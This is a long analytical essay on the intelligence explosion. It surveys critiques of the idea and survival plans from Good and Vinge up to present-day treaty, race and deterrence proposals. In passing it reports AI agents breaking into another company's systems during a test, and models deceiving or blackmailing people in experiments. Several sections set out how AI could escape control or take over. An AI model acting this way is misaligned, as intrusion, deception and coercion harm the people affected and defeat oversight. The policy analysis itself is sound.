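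The comparison with religion fits Moravec and Kurzweil well but fits Good much less well. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) treats Good as a forerunner and Vinge as a side contributor to a movement that Moravec and Kurzweil shaped. The five steps of Good's argument don't involve uploading, immortality or heaven, so someone could reject every religious element in Kurzweil's books and still expect an intelligence explosion.

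Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, goes further, saying that the parallels with religion "call into question the likelihood" of godlike machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He concedes that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike earlier prophets, can point to measurable progress, but he doubts that anyone can extrapolate their trends very far, because resources run out and surprises happen. This second argument doesn't depend on the parallels with religion.

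Science fiction writers have made the same comparison as a joke. "The rapture of the nerds", a phrase often traced to the novelist Ken MacLeod, likens the singularity to the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Charles Stross (2011) used the phrase and called the whole subject "computational theology". Stross, who had written a well-known novel about a singularity, admitted that he couldn't prove a sudden takeoff impossible. His main argument was that people would have little reason to build machines with wills of their own. They want a car that drives itself, but they don't want it to argue about the destination.

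One reader replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could. A better reply is that machines can get out of control without humanlike motives or moods, as OpenAI's agents later did when they broke into Hugging Face while carrying out an assigned test.

In a later post, Stross traced the singularity back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. A discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, raised the objection that this may be just guilt by association. One comment pointed out that Pythagoras being a vegetarian doesn't mean all geometers must be.

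### Who gains from the forecast

Other critics concentrate on money and power. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the most discussed version of this criticism in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs ranging from transhumanism, the wish to enhance people with technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. The S stands for singularitarianism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, asks why companies are spending so much on artificial general intelligence and cites Sam Altman's price of seven trillion dollars. According to Time, Gebru and Torres think these ideologies have links to eugenics, the discredited program to improve humanity through selective breeding.

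In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that dreams of superintelligence and space colonies help technology billionaires justify their pursuit of growth and power. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that both enthusiasts and doomsayers exaggerate what AI can do, and that companies benefit from this.

Recent events make the suspicion understandable. Salvaggio points out that METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic about two weeks before the company was due to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying that rivals might copy its techniques. OpenAI also promotes the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI). When it published two pieces about automated research on the same day, the programmer Simon Willison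 (2026) called it "RSI day at OpenAI" and suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI". Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, dismisses the resulting alarm as unfounded panic, though he grants that the idea is concerning on the face of it.

But the same forecast leads people to demand limits on these companies. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who thinks full autonomy would be "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Newsroom America (2026) lists a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that cites self-improvement as a reason to slow AI development. If a critic calls even that essay advertising, because it implies that Anthropic's product is extremely powerful, then the theory of motives fits anything a company might say and can't help anyone decide whether the forecast is true.

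### What origins and motives can show

Good's Bayesian methods can help judge these objections. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is close to automating its research, and then the company announces that it is. If the company would be equally likely to announce this whether or not it was true, the official's estimate should stay at 20%. The estimate should rise to about 33% if the company would be twice as likely to make the announcement when it was true as when it was false.

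A motive to exaggerate therefore makes the announcement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely than it was before the company spoke. To lower the probability, a critic needs evidence about the subject itself, such as an estimate of r below 1 or an experiment in which agents fail.

Similarly, the comparison with religion offers a fair reason to start with a low probability, since many prophecies have failed, but it can't replace an examination of the argument. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* follows the pattern of an apocalypse, in which atomic bombs destroy the old order and a peaceful world state follows. Readers couldn't have told from that pattern which part would come true. Atomic bombs existed 31 years later, but there is still no world state.

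The comparison is more useful as a warning about wishful thinking. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Kurzweil a "humane idealist" and no fanatic, but mentioned that Kurzweil takes hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chance of living to see the singularity. Someone hoping to live that long has a strong reason to prefer early dates. Readers can allow for this by judging superintelligence, mind uploading and eternal life as separate predictions, because evidence for the first does little to support the others.

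If companies gain from exaggeration and hold most of the evidence, governments should not have to take their word for it. Supporters of the argument from interests don't always draw this conclusion, but it is a good reason for the compulsory reporting and outside audits that Chan and colleagues recommend. With reliable figures, governments could see through the hype if the critics are right and would have an early warning if they are wrong.

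### A singularity that has already happened

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) says in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that "it was over by the close of 1918". In his account, that period shows all the usual signs. Technology grew in ways that even geniuses could not predict, transformed how people lived and thought, and overcame old limits of space and time. It also produced markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding.

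Shalizi introduced this idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it fits Vinge's definition of the singularity as a point where old models must be discarded. Someone planning for the future in 1750 could hardly have imagined the world of 1918. The economist Brad DeLong, who reprinted the post, writes that the pattern of working life has become almost unrecognizable even in the oldest professions.

Shalizi later applied the idea to AI with three other scholars in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that large models, like print, markets and bureaucracies, are a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than intelligent agents. A language model compresses an enormous body of text, much as a market price compresses millions of decisions into one number. Such compression is useful but leaves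 things out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

AI can still be important on this view, since print and markets helped to transform whole societies. In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Shalizi write that the singularity "began two centuries ago" and that AI is another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". Shalizi had said in 2010 that the singularity ended in 1918. This change of dates is less of a problem if the singularity is a metaphor than if it is a forecast.

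According to Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, Farrell and Shalizi also trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction, especially Vinge's. They object that a "dream of the '90s" still has so much influence. This account of the debates' origins leaves out I. J. Good.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) replies to the industrial comparison by arguing that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because people eventually brought each one under control with new norms and institutions. That process could take several generations, however, and an intelligence explosion would leave far less time. It would also involve machines designing better machines, which steam engines never did. Markets and bureaucracies have always needed people, who can resign, strike or vote, but an intelligence explosion might not.

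Farrell and colleagues recognize part of this difference. They write that social technologies work only because people supply new ideas and goals, and that artificial systems might one day do the same. In March 2025, they judged all existing systems to be very far from doing so. That judgment already looks dated, now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They also wrote that language models were no more like agents than library catalogs were, but a language model has since broken into another company's computers, which a library catalog cannot do.

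The history of print and markets is still useful to governments. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets with deposit insurance and financial regulators. It took sustained effort to create these protections, and they needed constant revision. The R Street Institute, a think tank, prefers such precedents because it thinks the singularity leaves policymakers with nothing to do. It compares planning for one to revising the tax code during a zombie apocalypse. But Good and Vinge took the singularity literally, and neither concluded that planning was useless.

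## How writers from Good to Chalmers imagined surviving it

Vinge subtitled his 1993 paper "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and several other early writers also had plans for surviving the singularity. They weren't all trying to save the same thing, which could be the human species, particular people, human control of events, or something people value that would continue without them. Saving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, if machines kept a few thousand people in a comfortable reserve, the species would survive, but nobody in the reserve would control anything.

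### Good's first answer and his last

Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He meant the survival of the species, and his main reason was probably the Cold War. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, argues that Good thought the nuclear arms race, war and pollution were too complex for people to solve without better thinking than their own. Good had also watched early computers help defeat Germany, so he had some reason to believe a machine could save the world.

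Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, inferred much of this from Good's life and from conversations with Good's friends, but the dates are consistent with his account. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traced the paper to talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963.

The word "early" matters to the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 1% a year. The total risk from 1965 to 2000 is about 30%, but it falls to about 12% if a machine removes the danger in 1978. Hurrying makes sense as long as it adds less than 18 percentage points of danger from the machine itself. Good knew the machine could be dangerous, since he made its docility a condition, but in 1965 he evidently thought this danger smaller than that of nuclear war.

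In his 1962 chapter, where he guessed at 1978 as the date, Good explained how he hoped people would stay in charge. There should eventually be only one such machine, an "oracle" under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the United States and the Soviet Union built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. Good called this a possible route to world government. The machines would also need to give political and economic advice, partly to make up for problems they had caused, such as overpopulation after the end of disease. Good was writing half in fun, but his plan has a serious weakness, because if the machines decide whether to merge, the United Nations controls them only for as long as they agree to it.

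By 1998, Good had changed his mind. The IEEE Computer Society was giving him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. Writing in the third person, he recalled his paper's opening sentence and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it only after Good's death, when Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy.

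Good still forecast an intelligence explosion, but he no longer hoped that machines would end the rivalry between states. He now expected that rivalry to make people lose control of the machines. "Suspects" is a cautious word. Barrat shares the gloomy view, so he had reason to play up the passage, and he gets some details wrong, such as placing Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8. But he quotes the biography directly, and its meaning is clear.

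### Vinge on why nobody can stop it

Vinge had blamed competition five years before Good did. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument has a gap, because Vinge also insisted that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would have no reason to race for something it could never own. Vinge could reply that the advantage comes from the useful systems developers build along the way, and that nobody knows which of them will be the last safe one. He thought the breakthrough would probably surprise even the researchers responsible for it. Lawmakers would then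 have to choose between an early limit, which would give up many useful systems and so tempt states to cheat, and a late one, which might come after the point of no return.

The ban on biological weapons failed in roughly the way Vinge predicted. President Nixon ended the American program to develop them in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning them, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

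The ban on blinding lasers has held up much better. By the mid-1990s, both the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and three decades later such lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war. Vinge was therefore wrong to suggest that banning a technology always means someone else gets it. But this ban was unusually easy to accept because armies had plenty of other weapons and could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs.

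AI has more in common with biological research, since the same work has peaceful and military uses and much of it can be done in secret. It is also far more profitable than either kind of weapon. But the most advanced AI currently needs large numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. Many current proposals to ban or slow AI rely on this difference to make possible the inspections that the 1972 treaty lacked.

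### Fates worse than extinction

Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could safely confine superhuman machines or bind them with rules. Vinge expected that such safeguards would fail or that the restricted machines would lose out to less restricted rivals. He wrote that if people could neither prevent nor contain the singularity, the result might be "pretty bad".

Vinge thought there might be worse possibilities than extinction. A superhuman mind would probably contain many components, some of them about as intelligent as a person. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so devoted to a single task that people today would consider them mentally ill. None of them would be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to humans left. This outcome could satisfy a plan that aimed only to preserve human intelligence.

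Vinge thought people might still influence the outcome, because they would start the process and even the largest avalanche begins with something small. They could try to set initial conditions that made a better result more likely, though he admitted that perhaps nobody would know which conditions those were.

One of Vinge's suggestions for living alongside superior minds came from Good. Vinge remembered hearing in the 1960s of Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He couldn't find where Good had published it, and most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it. Among equals, kindness often benefits the giver because the other person can return it. A superintelligence would need some other reason, such as expecting to meet a mind superior to itself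 that would judge it by its record. Vinge thought that if people managed to follow the rule themselves, that might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is, but people's treatment of farm animals is not encouraging.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge explored intelligence amplification at more length than any other nudge. He didn't want governments to cut AI research, but he wanted researchers to recognize that work on networks and interfaces could be as profound. Computer science departments could have taken on several of his projects in 1993. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and developing decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving it.

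Vinge saw direct links to the brain as a more distant project. He thought that even 100 bits per second, about a dozen typed characters, would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast link separate from the brain's existing pathways would be much harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

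The chess project is the easiest to judge now. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, with both players using computers, and for some years a good human partner made a chess program stronger. Today's programs are so strong that a human can add very little. Amplification may therefore keep people involved only for a while. So far, Vinge has also been wrong about which route would be easier, since the most capable systems of 2026 are separate machines and no brain link has made anyone superhuman.

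Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but by the end of the paper he was sure only that it might give people more options. An early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might turn out to be kinder than an enhanced human.

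Vinge had a doubt about even the best outcome, in which humans become their own successors, people who choose to remain unaltered are treated kindly, and anyone can live as long as the universe lasts. He thought that a mind of fixed capacity would start repeating itself after a few thousand years, so to live forever it would have to keep growing. When it had grown enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

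An adult may have little in common with the four-year-old they once were and still be the same person, so great change doesn't by itself mean death. Vinge's case is harder because he also expected minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which might make it unclear which later mind, if any, was the original person. He took some comfort in the thought that much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost, but he was then no longer talking about the survival of individuals.

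### Moravec's comfortable retirement

Moravec spoke at the same NASA symposium as Vinge but was much more relaxed about machines taking over. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to reason like humans by the 2030s and called them a possible "worthy successor" to humanity. He thought of them as descendants. In a 1995 Wired article listed in an Elon University collection of predictions, he said robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are".

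Moravec also had a detailed plan for the people who remained. Robots would first take over almost all productive work, and the money would go to the companies' owners. Without wages, everyone else would be unable to buy the goods, which in the extreme case would pile up in warehouses. Voters would therefore tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age toward birth. He saw a rough preview in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign workers supported comfortable citizens.

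In Moravec's plan, only humans would vote. Engineers would build the law into the machines that ran the companies, and law-abiding companies would act together against any that went wrong. People could turn themselves into machines, but they would have to leave Earth and give up their legal standing as humans, including their pension and vote. In return, they would receive enough money to settle in space. These emigrants and their machine neighbors would then grow and redesign themselves without limit, and Moravec expected the slower ones to be "eaten".

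In this plan, the species survives on Earth, individuals live well, and people formally stay in control, though that control is the weakest part of the plan. Moravec predicted that superintelligent companies would learn to manipulate their customers with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers would also be the voters who set the companies' taxes and laws. A company that could steer what people bought could presumably also steer how they voted, unless its built-in laws prevented this, and those laws would depend on the same voters. He also conceded that activities in space might threaten Earth, which would then have to rely on law-abiding machines for its defense.

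At the symposium's panel discussion, Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher who worked on robots for exploring Mars, asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. According to the transcript in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger answered that people would always invent new tasks for themselves. He added that there was a competition to reach "this place you don't want to go" and began to say what would happen to anyone who didn't get there first. Moravec thought people might go back to living somewhat like hunter-gatherers, with robots in place of the land.

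On the same panel, Krueger said he suspected that computers would cooperate unless someone programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be the ones whose makers had a motive to make them competitive. If Vinge was right, the race between developers could shape what the machines are like as well as when they arrive.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expected no such separation between humans and their successors. His *Reinventing humanity* describes a future in which people combine the power of their brains and computers until there is no distinction between the biological and the mechanical. His later book is subtitled "When We Merge with AI". *The Prophet*, a review of that book in The New Republic, presents his career as an attempt to replace the popular image of AI as an external threat, like the murderous computer HAL in *2001*.

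If people merged with machines, they would no longer need a way to survive them, but the merger would have to happen in time. A software company can release a better model within months, whereas a brain implant needs surgery, long trials and regulatory approval. Superintelligence might well arrive before people have any practical way to merge with it.

A successful merger could also leave little of the original person. Suppose the biological and machine parts of a mind begin with equal capacity, and the machine part doubles every year. After ten years, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total. Kurzweil regards the result as still human, because people made the technology and their minds grew into it. On his view the person survives, but someone who thinks a person needs a working human brain may see the merger as a slow replacement.

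### Chalmers's four outcomes

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers listed four possible places for humans in a world with greater-than-human AI:

| Outcome | What happens to people | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They die out | Plainly undesirable from a self-interested standpoint |
| Isolation | They live apart from the machines, perhaps in separate virtual worlds | Unattractive to many, because it cuts people off from progress |
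| Inferiority | They share a world with machines that surpass them | Perhaps unworkable, and likely to make human lives less significant |
| Integration | They become superintelligent themselves | Much the best, because people would be the machines' peers |

Moravec's plan combines several of Chalmers's categories. His retired humans are inferior to the machines that support them, and those who leave Earth become machines. Good originally hoped for an oracle that was superior to people in ability but took orders from them. Chalmers has no separate category for this. His closest is a version of inferiority in which the machines value human happiness above everything else, though he would still rather be their equal.

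Integration would start with enhancing the brain or uploading it into a computer. Chalmers thought that people who wanted to match the machines' speed would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. One method would scan a brain without destroying it and then run a copy of it. The original person would remain, no more intelligent than before. The copy might preserve that person's memories and values, but it is much less obvious that it would save the person.

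Chalmers also separated what would be good for people from what would be good overall. He thought that replacing humanity entirely with machines would plausibly be bad for humans, but could still be good from a neutral point of view if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Moravec seems to have held a similar view. Most governments presumably would not share it, since they answer to the people who would be replaced.

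Chalmers's advice to developers was mostly about values. He preferred AI that began as enhanced or copied humans, because it would probably share human values, faults included. If other kinds of AI came first, developers should give them values friendly to humans, test them in isolation, and make the earliest ones reluctant to create successors, so that any intelligence explosion would happen slowly. He wrote that people could not expect to survive in the long run even if an AI valued scientific progress and was merely indifferent to human existence.

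A sufficiently intelligent machine might work out the right values for itself. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". David Hume thought that a being could be perfectly rational and want anything at all. Chalmers leaned toward Hume, but his caution makes sense even for someone undecided, because trying to give machines good values would only waste some time if Kant was right, while neglecting to do so could be fatal if Hume was. Like Vinge, though, Chalmers admitted that competition might lead developers to ignore such precautions.

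### Miller's advice to individuals

Most of these plans need the cooperation of governments, companies or the machines themselves. In *Singularity Rising*, whose subtitle refers to "surviving and thriving", the economist James Miller (2012) asks what an ordinary person should do. He discusses jobs, families and wealth, and gives advice on careers and investments.

Miller argued that the usual rules about saving, education and long-term investment become less reliable as rapid technological change approaches. A couple who expect either great abundance or extinction by 2050 have little reason to save for that year, since money would be either unnecessary or useless. But Miller also considered a future in which cheap software copies of human minds push wages down toward subsistence. The couple should then save as much as they can, because they would struggle to live on wages but might do very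 well if they owned shares or land. Someone who doesn't know which future is coming should probably save anyway, since extra savings would do little harm if abundance came and could be essential if wages collapsed.

No career or investment would protect anyone from extinction, so Miller turned to collective measures against it, including research on aligning AI with human goals and ways to limit arms races between states and between companies.

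## Present-day plans for survival: stop, race, deter, pace or prepare

Vinge, Good and Moravec made plans for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Since 2024, other writers have made plans that name particular companies, chips and governments. Some want states to ban superintelligence, and others want the United States to build it first. Others propose that rival states threaten each other's projects, that companies slow down together, or that society prepare for the consequences. The planners disagree mainly about whether anyone could control a superintelligence and whether rival states could be sure that the others were holding back.

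### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a worldwide halt. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Developers create a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well in training, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Nobody can yet tell from the numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. Natural selection shaped people to like energy-rich food, yet they invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to help people might pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. A superintelligence with such a goal would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live.

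This argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence that took thirty years to build could be just as dangerous. An explosion would make matters worse by leaving less time to find and correct mistakes.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei objects to the claim that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. He thinks its supporters mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. Researchers at Anthropic have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text and don't single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. But Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, and he describes experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people.

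However, one can argue for stopping without being certain of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is the best argument for a ban, because many people who reject Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast still believe there is a risk of that size. Amodei himself has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

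How long a ban should last depends on how much it would reduce the risk and how many lives would be lost by waiting. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. But roughly 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that people could control might prevent many of those deaths. A ban lasting decades would therefore have to remove a large part of the risk to be justified, unless governments also give weight to the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

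Public support for a ban became more visible in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, published its Statement on Superintelligence. A draft of Sanders's data center bill later quoted the statement's call for a prohibition. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Its one-sentence demand leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and how anyone would check compliance.

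### How a ban might work

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, wrote a full treaty to fill in those details. A preliminary version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the book's website in answer to questions from members of Congress and others, with a warning that the institute's staff are not policy experts. In the full draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs by their number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

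| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could permit specialized systems for purposes such as medicine.

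Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed just under the chip limit could not easily exceed the training limit.

That protection would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach in about three weeks the level of ability that takes them five years today. The limit on chips would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say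 they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limits last.

Checking compliance would rely on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records and electricity use. Inspectors would have physical access to data centers, and any member could ask for an inspection at short notice. Forbidden research is harder to detect than a data center, but probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Authorities could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

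If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its facilities. A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A government might hesitate to join a treaty that was so hard to leave.

A treaty like this could also help an oppressive government, because it would let officials monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this danger but think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could then end up in control of the most powerful technology in history. Their argument is strongest if members limit what inspectors may look for, as the draft tries to do.

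The greatest obstacle is that the United States and China don't want to stop, as Scher and colleagues admit. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might reach the same point in a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss, and proposes proceeding in stages. The two governments would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together. Binding limits would come only after that.

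The staged approach is realistic about diplomacy, but AI has meanwhile been advancing. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to stop development before AI could automate AI research. They warned that once such a system existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new models, which would be more intrusive. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of those controls.

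In September 2026, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, called in *Statement* for every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also called for licensing of AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Four days later, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, called in *Statement* for governments to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. He also wanted more investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

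The effect of these demands depends on how "recursive self-improvement" is defined. Nobody was yet doing it in the strict sense, so companies could accept a halt without changing anything. If the term includes any use of AI to develop better AI, a halt would forbid much of their daily work. A useful rule would need to fall between the two, perhaps by limiting how much research a company may run without human review.

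### A race to build it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the opposite policy in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of automated researchers, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States and its allies to develop it before China did.

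Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to protect their models and research secrets from foreign spies, and to build their largest data centers in the United States or allied democracies. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have to take charge through a national project, because no start-up could handle superintelligence safely.

His best argument is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country two years ahead of its rivals can stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still finish first. If its lead were only two months, it would fall behind during the same pause, so its leaders would be tempted to ignore the fault.

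In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress has not created such a program. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency with the Manhattan Project's, but it was meant to give scientists AI tools, using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, rather than to build superintelligence.

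The race went ahead mostly with private money. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bet on companies supplying the AI boom. His forecast that AI would take over a growing share of AI research has held up well so far, but the government project he expected has not appeared.

The original Manhattan Project shows that a race can begin with a mistake about a rival, continue after the mistake is discovered, and produce only a short monopoly. The United States began the project because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, tested its own bomb only four years after the first American test.

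In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object that the commission's plan assumes rivals would let the United States win. A government that expected American superintelligence to end its independence would have strong reason to steal the models or attack the data centers. Supporters of racing can reply that China will pursue the technology whether or not the United States does, and that a democracy is a safer winner. That reply assumes that the winner can control what it builds and that its lead is long enough to leave time for safety work. Scher and colleagues estimated a lead of only six months.

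### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang conclude in their paper that states should use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. Wang joined Meta a few months later to lead its work on superintelligence, although he had just warned that such projects invite attack.

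They call their plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In the nuclear version, mutual assured destruction, a country that launches an attack can expect a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, states would act before a rival got superintelligence, and each would know that the others could wreck its project. Their threats would become more severe in stages:

1. Spies watch the rival's AI projects.
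2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the power plants or cooling systems that its data centers need.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This ladder is meant to make its higher steps unnecessary. A government that sees its training runs fail and knows that worse could follow should prefer to negotiate. The paper also suggests that states make the arrangement more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke them, building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting others inspect their projects.

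Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They expect it to be the most likely way for one state to get far ahead, and also a likely way to lose control. Their plan has an advantage over both the ban and the race because states don't have to trust each other. Fear of a rival's superintelligence is enough to motivate them.

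*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics. The most serious doubt is whether a state could detect an intelligence recursion in time to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold points out that AI development is hard to observe and that abilities can jump without warning. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's treaty, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

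Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that leading AI needs data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. If a recursion turned out to be too fast, states could agree to act earlier.

The reply on timing is reasonable, since Chan and colleagues' illustrative model takes about 17 months to reach a tenfold speedup. The reply on visibility is weaker. A satellite can find a data center, but it can't show whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments inside. A software intelligence explosion needs no new buildings, so from outside, the AI company might appear to be operating normally. States would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages or inspectors.

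False alarms would be common. Suppose one project in twenty is carrying out a recursion, and that spies detect 90% of the real cases but also wrongly accuse 10% of the others. About two-thirds of their warnings would then be false, so a state that attacked on every warning would usually be attacking an ordinary project.

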